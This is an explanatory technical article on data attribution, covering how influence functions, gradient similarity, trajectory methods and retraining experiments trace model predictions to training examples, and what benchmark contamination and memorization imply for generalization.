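# Tracing a Model's Individual Predictions to Its Training Data, and What This Shows About Generalization

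## What it means for a prediction to depend on training data

Data attribution is a branch of machine learning research that traces a model's outputs back to the examples it learned from. An attribution method scores how much each training example contributed to one output. Researchers call the input and output under study the query. In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) break any such method into three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, which units of training data to credit for it, and how to measure the influence of those units on that behaviour. The field bears on the old question of whether a model's correct answer to a new input comes from something general it has learned or from a handful of training examples that happen to resemble the input.

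### Training, testing and memorization

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It turns an input, such as a photograph or the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. To train the model, a program runs it on a collection of examples called the training set. The program compares the model's output on each example with the right answer and computes a number called the loss, which grows with the error. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss.

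Developers want a model to generalize, meaning to perform well on new inputs from the same source, but a low loss on the training set is little evidence that it will. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) recall in *SoK* that even fairly small neural networks can fit large datasets with random labels, where there is nothing general to learn. Strictly, generalization is measured by the average loss over everything the source could produce, which nobody can compute. Developers estimate it by averaging the loss over a test set held back from training. The estimate is only as good as the test set is representative, and only if the test set really is separate from the training set.

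People often describe memorization as the opposite of generalization. Usynin and colleagues think this distinction artificial, and they adopt a definition that makes memorization measurable. The memorization score of a training example is how much more often a model gets that example right when it is in the training set than when it is not:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ in training}) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out})$$

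If models label a photograph correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 30% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.65. A photograph with a wrong label will score high, because nothing else in the data leads a model to that label. A correctly labelled photograph of a rare kind of truck will also score high. But a model that has memorized that photograph may also recognize other trucks of the same kind, so memorizing one example can be how a model generalizes to another.

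### Why a held-out test set no longer settles the matter

The test set used to work as a check because developers knew what was in the training set. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes how this changed. Language models train on lightly curated crawls of the web, and the people testing a model usually neither know nor control what was in its training data. A weaker model can then outscore a stronger one because its training data included more material like the test, much as a weaker student can do better by preparing for the exam. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training just before the test. This makes comparisons between models fairer but doesn't show where any single answer came from.

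Filters that remove copies of test questions from training data can miss most of the items that pose the same problems in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish the data, for semantic duplicates. These are training items that are worded differently from a test item but pose the same problem, or a problem whose solution is enough to solve it. The researchers searched all of the later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the much larger first-stage text. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test set from the programming contest site CodeForces. Of the filters that developers commonly use, the best removed 6.5% of the CodeForces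 duplicates, and all of them together removed about 11%. Together, they removed under 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

These duplicates also raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues mixed rewritten versions of half of a reasoning benchmark, MuSR, into the training data of three models, at a rate meant to match what they had found in existing training data. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained on clean data, though for Olmo 3 part of the gap arose because the clean model's accuracy fell. The researchers grant that this might not matter in practice if training data eventually covers every common task, but it would still matter for uncommon ones.

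### The counterfactual question

Researchers use data attribution to study whether a model would still have given a particular answer if certain examples had not been in its training set, rather than to measure its overall score.

The simplest version removes a single example. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, define the leave-one-out effect of a training example $z$ on a query $q$ as

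$$\text{LOO}(z, q) = L(q;\ D \setminus z) - L(q;\ D)$$

where $D$ is the training set and $L(q; D)$ is the loss on the query of a model trained on $D$. A positive value means that the answer got worse without $z$, so $z$ had been helping. Group removal does the same with a whole set of related examples. One can also turn the question round and look for the least that one would have to remove. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, define the data support of a test input as the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes models misclassify that input on average.

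The words "on average" are needed because two models can differ even when they are trained on the same data. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, and Deng and colleagues add that even numerical rounding in the hardware can contribute. This run-to-run noise can be larger than the effect of removing one example, so if the answer changes after a single retraining without that example, the change is only weak evidence that the example mattered.

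### Searching, estimating and retraining

Researchers approach the counterfactual question in three ways, which differ a good deal in cost and in what they can establish.

The method that needs the least computation is to search the training data for text that resembles the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a response from an OLMo model, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, and finds the passages that occur word for word in the training data. Searching the 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 4.5 seconds because the system uses an index that sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. In one example, the model correctly solved a competition problem in combinatorics, and the search found one step of its calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, verbatim in the training data.

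That shows that the model could have learned the step from the document, but not that it needed the document. A model that had read many similar calculations might have produced the same line without this one. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output. Search can also miss causes, because a document may help produce an answer without sharing any wording with it.

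A second approach uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a training example. Gradients measure how the loss on an example changes with small changes in each parameter. If training on a document changes the parameters in a way that also lowers the loss on the query, the document probably helped. The best-known estimate is the influence function, which approximates the effect of removing or reweighting an example without having to retrain the model.

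Text search and gradient methods often pick out different documents. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared them on factual questions, using a model with 8 billion parameters. An older text-search method that ranks passages by shared words was better at finding passages that state the fact. Their gradient method was better at finding passages that influenced the model, meaning that one more training step on such a passage raised the probability of the right answer by more. Some of the most influential passages did not contain the fact and seemed to reinforce general expectations, such as which names are common. Later comparisons of how well the methods find supporting passages are mixed. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), text search beats gradient methods on some tests and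 loses on others.

The third approach is to remove the data and retrain the model. It is the only one of the three that observes the counterfactual directly, and it can show cause. But as Ilyas and colleagues point out about their own method, the results describe how models trained with a given recipe tend to behave, which may differ from how one particular model arrived at its answer. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 training runs to measure the leave-one-out effects of just 50 training examples on GPT2-small, a small language model designed in 2019. For each of 50 random seeds, there was one run with all the data and 50 runs that each left out one example. Even one extra run of the largest language models is out of reach for most researchers, so most retraining experiments use small models or only the last stage of training.

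### Two copies of the same example

Even a perfectly measured leave-one-out effect can be misleading, as a nearest-neighbour classifier shows. This very simple learner stores its training set and labels a new input by copying the label of the closest stored example.

Suppose the task is to tell limes from lemons by weight. The training set contains two limes that weigh exactly 60 grams each and two lemons that weigh 100 and 110 grams. The new fruit to classify is a lime that weighs 65 grams.

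| Removed from the training set | Closest remaining fruit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lime, 60 g | Lime |
| Either lime | The other lime, 60 g | Lime |
| Either lemon | Lime, 60 g | Lime |
| Both limes | Lemon, 100 g | Lemon |

Removing any one of the four fruits leaves the answer unchanged, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. By that measure, the limes matter no more than the lemons, but the answer depends entirely on the limes. Removing both limes flips it, so the pair is the answer's data support. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that removing a group of related examples often has a larger effect than the sum of the individual effects. In this example, that sum is zero.

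Bai and Zhi (2026) prove a general version in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* They consider a training set divided into groups of interchangeable examples. Having one example from a group is as good as having them all, and having none lowers the model's accuracy by a fixed amount. If every group has at least two examples, the leave-one-out effect of every example is exactly zero, no matter how much accuracy the model would lose without a whole group. Real examples are rarely perfectly interchangeable, so in practice the effects should be small rather than exactly zero.

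Some scores handle copies better. One is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages what an example adds over every order in which the examples could arrive. If a correct answer counts as 1 and anything else as 0, each lime adds 1 when it comes before the other lime and nothing when it comes after, so each lime has a value of one half. The lemons have a value of zero. However, Usynin and colleagues report an argument that the insensitivity of leave-one-out effects to copies suits the study of memorization, where the aim is to find rare examples that nothing else in the data could replace.

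A leave-one-out effect of zero therefore does not show that an answer is independent of the training data, because other examples may support the same answer. Most facts worth knowing appear more than once in web text. In the set of facts that Chang and colleagues used, an average of 2.5 sentences supported each fact, counting only the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. Experimenters can remove all the supporting examples as a group, but this works only if they find every copy. If a paraphrase remains, the model may still give the same answer, which would then look more independent of the data than it is.

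### Measures of training coverage

Because retraining takes so much compute, researchers often measure training coverage instead, which is how well the training data represents what is needed to handle a given test input. Different ways of measuring coverage can give conflicting results for the same input.

Exact matching checks whether all or part of the test input appears word for word in the training data. Counting finds how many training examples contain the relevant elements. For example, Chang and colleagues count the documents that mention both names that a fact connects.

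Nearest-neighbour similarity measures how similar the test input is to the closest training example. Researchers usually compute it from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces so that related items get similar lists. The most recent of the four measures, k-coverage, counts an input as covered if one can reach it from training examples by swapping fragments that behaved identically in at least k shared contexts.

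High similarity between a training item and a test question is limited evidence that the model's answer depends on that item. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on items from its own training data whose embeddings were closest to those of MuSR questions, excluding duplicates. Accuracy on MuSR barely changed from its initial 66%. The same procedure for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, lowered accuracy from 37% to 23%.

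### Two kinds of dependence

A model may need training examples to acquire a skill at all, and it may also need examples similar to each particular input. The second need casts more doubt on a claim that the model generalizes, but the two are easy to confuse in experiments that remove training data.

Suppose four training points follow the rule y = 2x, with x equal to 1, 2, 3 and 10. One learner fits a straight line through them, and another copies the y value of the nearest neighbour. For a new input of 9.5, the line gives 19, which is right, and the nearest neighbour gives 20, which is close. If we remove the point at 10 and retrain, the line still gives 19, because the other three points determine the same line. The nearest neighbour is now the point at 3, so the second learner's answer drops to 6. The line-fitting learner also depends on data, since one point alone would not determine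 the line, but it needs no example near 9.5.

The fitted line is a simple example of a learned procedure, a computation that a model applies in the same way to every input of a task, regardless of how common that input was in training. It also shows how training examples can help with an input they do not resemble. In work on language, researchers call training examples direct evidence if they contain the tested fact or construction, and indirect evidence if they lack it but still help the model learn it.

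A single training example can have a large effect even on a model that doesn't predict by looking up neighbouring examples. One badly misplaced point can tilt a fitted line by any amount, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note, but the tilt shifts predictions far from the point as well as close to it. To tell whether a model looks up neighbours, one therefore has to check which predictions an example changes, as well as how much it changes them.

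Both patterns occur in language models. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of the MBPP exercises, accuracy rose by 17 points on that half and by only 2 on the other. Training on half of MuSR in the same way raised accuracy on both halves by about 21 points, so that gain evidently did not require a copy of each question. It may still have required questions of the same type, because accuracy on a different set of mystery puzzles stayed flat. That comparison is weak, though, because the model was close to guessing on those puzzles from the start. Whether the MuSR gain counts as a skill or as reliance on nearby examples depends on how similar an example must be to count as nearby, and therefore on which measure of coverage one uses.

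## Estimating the effect of removing a training example without retraining

The influence function comes from robust statistics, where statisticians in the 1970s used it to study how far a single observation could shift a fitted model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. The method uses calculus to find how the fitted model responds to a very small change in how much a training example counts, then extrapolates from that change to estimate the effect of removing the example completely.

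### Deriving the formula

Suppose a model has parameters $\theta$ and $n$ training examples, and training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that give the lowest average loss $J(\theta)$. Now give one example $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimizes

$$J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta), \qquad J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Every example already has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$, while $\epsilon = 1/n$ adds a second copy. We write $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ for the best parameters when $z$ has extra weight $\epsilon$.

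The derivation uses first and second derivatives of the loss. The gradient $\nabla L(z, \theta)$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The Hessian $H$ is a table of second derivatives of the average loss, which measure how each slope changes as each parameter changes. If the average loss is a bowl with $\hat\theta$ at the bottom, the Hessian describes how sharply the bowl curves in every direction.

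At the bottom of a bowl all the slopes are zero, so

$$\nabla J(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero as well. At $\epsilon = 0$ that gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

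Multiplying the gradient of the loss on $z$ by the inverse Hessian estimates how far the parameters would move if $z$ were removed. The same gradient produces a large change in directions where the total loss is nearly flat, and a small one where it curves sharply, because moving the parameters there would quickly raise the loss on the other examples.

The last step is the chain rule, which turns a change in the parameters into a change in the loss on the query $q$:

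$$I(z, q) = \frac{dL(q, \hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

This is the influence of $z$ on $q$. Removal corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is

$$\text{LOO}(z, q) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, I(z, q)$$

A negative influence means that giving $z$ more weight would lower the loss on the query, so $z$ helps and its estimated leave-one-out effect is positive. Some papers use the opposite sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for example, a positive score means that removing the training example would make the model less confident.

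### The mean of three numbers

Suppose a model consists of a single number $\theta$ and is trained on the examples 2, 4 and 9 with the squared loss $(z - \theta)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 5. Removing the 9 and refitting gives 3, a change of −2.

The influence estimate uses the gradient of the loss on 9 at $\theta = 5$, which is $2(5 - 9) = -8$, and the Hessian of the average loss, which is 2 because each example's loss has a second derivative of 2. Increasing the weight on the 9 therefore changes the fit at a rate of $-\tfrac{1}{2} \times (-8) = 4$. Removing the 9 changes its weight by $-1/3$, so the estimated change in the fit is $-4/3$, which has the correct sign but is only two thirds the size of the actual change.

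The gap arises because the Hessian still includes the 9, so the formula divides by three even though only two numbers remain after the removal. In general, removing $z$ changes a mean by $(\hat\theta - z)/(n-1)$, and the influence estimate is $(\hat\theta - z)/n$, so the estimate is always $(n-1)/n$ of the actual change. That factor is 0.67 with three examples but 0.999 with a thousand, where the gap is too small to matter.

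Estimating the change in a query's loss from the change in the fit adds a different error. If the query is the number 3, its loss is 4 before the removal and 0 afterwards, so the true leave-one-out effect is −4 and the 9 was harmful. The formula gives $4 \times (-4/3)$, or about −5.3, which would make the loss negative, an impossible value for a square. This happens because the formula treats the loss as a straight line with the slope it has when the fit is 5, whereas the real loss levels off as the fit approaches 3. This error also shrinks when a removal barely changes the model, as is normal when removing one example from very many.

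### From three numbers to billions of parameters

With one parameter, the inverse Hessian is just a division by 2. With a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries. It may not even have an inverse, because the loss surface of a real network can be flat in some directions and curve downwards in others. Researchers usually substitute the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a small amount of curvature $\lambda$ in every direction, which is known as damping:

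$$I(z, q) \approx -\nabla L(q)^\top (G + \lambda\,\mathrm{Id})^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where Id is the identity matrix. The order of the calculation also saves work. One multiplies the query's gradient by the inverse matrix once, then takes the product of the result with the gradient of each training example.

Koh and Liang did the compute-intensive multiplication with a procedure called LiSSA, which never writes the matrix out. It works like finding 1/0.5 by adding 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on until the sum is close enough to 2. Each term takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate answer often requires thousands of terms.

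*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses an approximation called EK-FAC, which requires less computation and treats each layer of the network separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates that matrix with two tables of a million entries each. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other records how the gradients at its outputs vary together. These tables determine a set of directions. EK-FAC then measures the curvature along each direction and uses these measurements to correct the approximation, which is easy to invert.

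This made it possible to estimate influences in language models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 300 million in the largest earlier application. Grosse and colleagues found that the influential text was more abstractly related to the query in larger models. They looked only at some of each model's layers and searched only a fraction of its training text, so they probably missed sequences more influential than those they report.

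Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, point out that EK-FAC's error does not disappear however much data one uses to fit the two tables. Their method avoids the Hessian. It moves the trained parameters randomly within a small neighbourhood and records the losses on $z$ and $q$ along the way. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, $z$ helps $q$. They report that this predicts the results of retraining about as well as the best classical approximations and takes less compute when there are few queries, though the random walk may not cover the neighbourhood evenly.

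The cheapest option is to leave out the Hessian and compare gradients directly. One extra training step on $z$ with step size $\eta$ changes the loss on the query by about

$$-\eta\, \nabla L(q)^\top \nabla L(z)$$

so the product of the two gradients indicates how much that step would help. Researchers call this product Grad-Dot. Grad-Cos first scales both gradients to the same length, so that an example doesn't score highly just because its gradient is large, and TracIn averages the product over several points in training. TrackStar, the gradient method that Chang and colleagues used in their comparison with text search, combines ideas from both families. It compresses the gradients, corrects them for curvature with an approximate Hessian, and scales them to the same length.

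Ignoring curvature can make harmful training examples look helpful. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and looked at one test image of a 7. Without the Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images overlap to some degree. Many of the training 7s were harmful once the Hessian was included.

### Following an example through the training run

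All of these scores except TracIn's come from the finished model alone. Another family of methods works from a record of the training run. In stochastic gradient descent, the simplest common way to train a network, each step adds up the gradients of a small batch of examples and moves the parameters against that sum, scaled by a learning rate $\eta$. If one drops $z$ from the batch at step $s$, the parameters immediately afterwards differ by $\eta_s \nabla L(z, \theta_s)$. Later steps then alter that difference, because the gradients depend on where the parameters are. To a first approximation, step $t$ multiplies the difference by $\mathrm{Id} - \eta_t H_t$, where $H_t$ is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. After $T$ steps, the change in the query's loss is about

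$$\eta_s\, \nabla L(q, \theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (\mathrm{Id} - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla L(z, \theta_s)$$

With one parameter, a curvature of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies the difference by 0.8, so about 11% of it is left after ten more steps.

The ordinary influence function doesn't account for this timing. It gives two identical documents the same score even if the model saw one at the start of training and the other at the end, as Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) note in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. In the step-by-step formula, similar documents also affect each other's influence, so an early document about quantum computing matters less to the final model if many others on the subject come after it. When Wang and colleagues applied their version of this formula to a 410-million-parameter language model, influence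 was high very briefly at the start of training, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end.

Multiplying that many matrices takes a lot of computation, and the methods handle this differently. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the training run into segments and treats the curvature as constant within each one. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, describe SOURCE as a hybrid of influence functions and full differentiation through training. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, differentiates through the recorded training run, though in *MathaMAGICal* (2026) it predicted the results of retraining only over short windows.

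*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the accuracy of such estimates by comparing them with the actual effect of dropping one example from one step and repeating the rest of the run with the same batches. This comparison excludes most run-to-run noise. A large part of the error arose because the formula assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, while developers of modern networks nearly always use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to set the size and direction of each step. Dropping an example changes those averages too. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula that tracks the averages and measured the rank correlation between its estimates and the true effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

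| Model and training text | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia articles | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia articles | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in every setting tested, but some of the largest relative gains mean little. For one small image classifier, the improvement was 500%, from 0.015 to 0.090, but 0.090 is still close to useless.

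Most of the remaining error comes from treating each training step as linear, so it grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. On small image classifiers, the corrected formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when that batch came near the end of training. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to predict, without retraining, which examples have badly wrong estimates, and its correlation with the actual errors was 0.83 to 0.89. The largest model they tested was Llama 3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. If the pattern holds at larger scale, these methods will be least accurate for answers that depend on text from early in a long training run.

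### Checking estimates against retraining

Koh and Liang checked their estimates by removing single examples. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small neural network the correlation was 0.86, but the setup made this test easier. The network had only 2,616 parameters, and Koh and Liang compared the 100 most influential examples for one test image and continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again.

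Because single removals usually have tiny effects, many researchers now remove larger sets and compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They choose $M$ sets of training examples. For each set, they add up the estimated effects of removing its members, which gives the predicted effect. They then retrain without the set, preferably several times, and record the average change in the model's output. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects. If there are no ties, it equals

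$$\text{LDS} = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{M(M^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the predicted and measured ranks of set $i$.

The numbers 2, 4 and 9 are enough for a small example with four sets, taking the fitted value as the output.

| Removed | Predicted change | Measured change | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | +1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | +1/3 | +0.5 | 2 | 2 |
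| 9 | −4/3 | −2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 and 9 | −1 | −3 | 3 | 4 |

Two of the ranks are off by one, so the sum of squares is 2 and the score is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

The mistake involves the pair. Removing $k$ of $n$ numbers changes their mean by $n/(n-k)$ times the sum of the individual estimates, so the sum underestimates the change more as $k$ grows. If every removed set in the table had contained two numbers, each prediction would have been a third of the true change, the order would have been right, and the LDS would have been a perfect 1. A high score therefore shows that a method puts removals in the right order, but not that it predicts the size of their effects correctly, and that size determines whether a removal would make a correct answer wrong.

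### Networks with many solutions and unfinished training

The derivation assumed that training finds a single best set of parameters. But neural networks have many good solutions, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them exactly. In 2021, Basu, Pope and Feizi argued from retraining experiments that influence functions are fragile in deep networks and often predict the wrong effect.

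Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke the disagreement into five parts. In the networks they tested, three of these were much larger than the other two:

- A network that starts again from its initial parameters may settle on a different solution from the one that the formula perturbs.
- Damping holds the estimate close to the existing parameters, whereas retraining can move them anywhere.
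- If the original training stopped early, training further without $z$ also improves the fit to everything else, which has nothing to do with $z$.

The straight-line approximation and the errors in inverting the matrix mattered less. Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula gives fairly accurate estimates of a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, one starts from the trained model and adjusts the parameters to make the model forget $z$, raising the loss on $z$ while penalizing changes to the model's predictions on the training data and large moves from the original parameters. Leave-one-out retraining instead produces a model that was never trained on $z$.

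They removed 20 random training images of handwritten digits, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with three versions of the truth. These are the rank correlations:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training of the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
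| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each figure is rough because it comes from only 20 removals, but the difference between the first and last columns is too large to be chance. Bae and colleagues argue that the nudged model is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is a poorer substitute for retraining when the aim is to learn whether a model would have acquired an ability without certain data, because a model nudged away from one document keeps whatever else it learned with that document's help. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against this kind of nudged model, not against retraining, and they expect their estimates to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits inside a network.

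### Noise between training runs

Another possible explanation for the near-zero correlations with retraining is that the retraining results are themselves mostly noise. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested this on training sets small enough to examine every pair of training and test images. They trained ten networks with each image and ten without it, used the last five saved versions of each, and tested statistically whether the image consistently affected the loss. The test yields a p-value, the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the true average effect were zero. By convention, researchers treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

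When the networks started from different random parameters, the average p-value was 0.33 on a set of 150 handwritten digits and 0.69 on a set of 500 colour photographs. So for most pairs, even retraining could not show whether the training image mattered. When the starting parameters were the same and only the order of the data varied, the average for the digits fell to 0.025, so much of the noise came from the starting parameters. Larger networks were noisier. A few pairs had clear effects in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for such pairs.

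They also found that none of the estimation methods they tested gave average scores that correlated with the average effects of retraining. One method, Grad-Cos, was far more consistent from run to run than the effects it was supposed to estimate. Getting the same attribution score on every run is therefore weak evidence that the score is right.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) take a more hopeful view of the same problem in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, arguing that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but not invalid. Training on a dataset draws one model at random from a distribution of possible models, and removing an example shifts that distribution slightly. An attribution method should be expected to predict this shift, not the particular model that one retraining happens to produce. The shift from removing a single example is so small that it takes many training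 runs to detect.

This approach, called distributional data attribution, can also detect effects that an average hides. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one training point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A method based only on the average would have ranked this point well below another one.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive influence functions without assuming that the loss has a single lowest point. They start with the step-by-step calculation described above and let training continue indefinitely. If the learning rate shrinks at a suitable rate and the parameters settle into one of possibly many local minima, the calculation converges to the influence function, apart from a component along directions in which the loss is flat. In a test on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the calculation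 and the influence function reached about 90% late in training. One can then approximate a model retrained without an example by adding the shift that the influence function gives to any trained model.

This answers the objection about many solutions better than the one about unfinished training, because the proof requires training to run long enough to converge. Wang and colleagues note that large language models are often trained on each document only once and stop well before that point. For such models, the result gives a reason why influence functions might work, but experiments are still needed to show whether they do.

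### Groups of documents that support the same answer

Removing more data at once makes the effect easier to detect above the noise, but it also makes the influence function less accurate, because the function is a straight-line estimate that gets worse as the change grows. When Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of a training set, the error from this approximation rose sharply. Koh and Liang had already called the effect of removing a whole subpopulation an open question. Adding up individual scores also leaves out interactions between examples, such as the one between the two limes in the nearest-neighbour example.

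*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, from October 2026, tests how such repetition affects gradient methods. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts, so that it could have learned each fact only from the documents that expressed it. One task defined new functions that always return the same value. The researchers varied the number of documents that expressed each fact and checked how many of these documents each method ranked at the top. As the number rose from 1 to 50, the share that EK-FAC ranked at the top fell from 0.70 to 0.45. For TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, it fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the query reduced TRAK's share to almost nothing.

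The test measures whether a method can find the whole group of documents that teach a fact, which is often more useful than estimating the effect of leaving out one of them. When 50 documents teach the same fact, the leave-one-out effect of each is probably close to zero, so these falls don't necessarily mean that a method estimates those effects wrongly.

The study traces much of the failure to two features of the usual calculation. A document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few of them carry the fact. And the standard training loss gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the right token, then

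$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1 - p)\, \nabla\!\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

so at a probability of 0.99 the gradient has only 1% of the size it would have under the loss on the right, the negative log-odds. A well-learned fact is exactly where $p$ is close to 1. The researchers therefore computed gradients from the negative log-odds and averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, Grad-Dot had found 1% of the right documents. It found 30% with the top tokens alone, 35% with the new loss alone, and all of them with both.

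A model never trains on the negative log-odds, so these scores no longer directly estimate the effect of removing a document, but retraining shows that they are still useful. On a separate set of real facts, the researchers removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model eight times. Accuracy on the facts dropped by 8% with TRAK's usual ranking and by 40% with the new loss. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. The 8% drop was small because the usual ranking had missed documents the model depended on, but on its own it could have been mistaken for evidence that the model hardly depended on particular documents.

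## Image classifiers whose correct answers rest on a few training images

Some image classifiers are small enough to retrain thousands of times, so researchers can remove training images and observe the effect instead of estimating it from gradients. Feldman and Zhang (2020) did this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* to test a theory about why networks memorize. They trained enough models to study individual pairs of training and test images.

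### Why rare examples are worth memorizing

Neural networks often fit nearly all of their training data, including mislabelled and unusual images that seem useless for learning. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that a model may have to fit these images too to reach the best achievable accuracy. His explanation, the long-tail theory, applies when rare kinds of example together make up a large share of the data.

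The theory treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, differ in species, angle and background. A model may be unable to label a subpopulation reliably until it has trained on at least one member, and many subpopulations will have exactly one member in a training set of $n$ examples. Memorizing that example's label improves accuracy on later members if the subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all data, but gains nothing if the example is an outlier that nothing in the test data resembles. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a model has to memorize the outliers too in order to benefit from the useful examples.

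Feldman calculated what it costs not to. If a model gets the label of a once-seen example wrong, the expected loss in accuracy is the average frequency of subpopulations that appear exactly once:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation, and the factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ is proportional to the chance of seeing it exactly once.

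Suppose useful subpopulations each have a frequency of $1/n$ and outliers a frequency of $1/(100n)$, and there are 100 times as many kinds of outlier as useful subpopulations. When $n$ is large, a useful subpopulation has a probability of about 0.37 of appearing exactly once, and an outlier about 0.01. Because there are so many kinds of outlier, they account for 73% of the once-seen examples. The average frequency of the subpopulations these examples come from is still $0.27/n + 0.73/(100n)$, or about $0.28/n$. If a learner ignored all the once-seen examples, its expected error would rise by about that much for each one, even though most of them are useless.

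Feldman considered a more realistic distribution, with 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. With ten classes, failing to fit them lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

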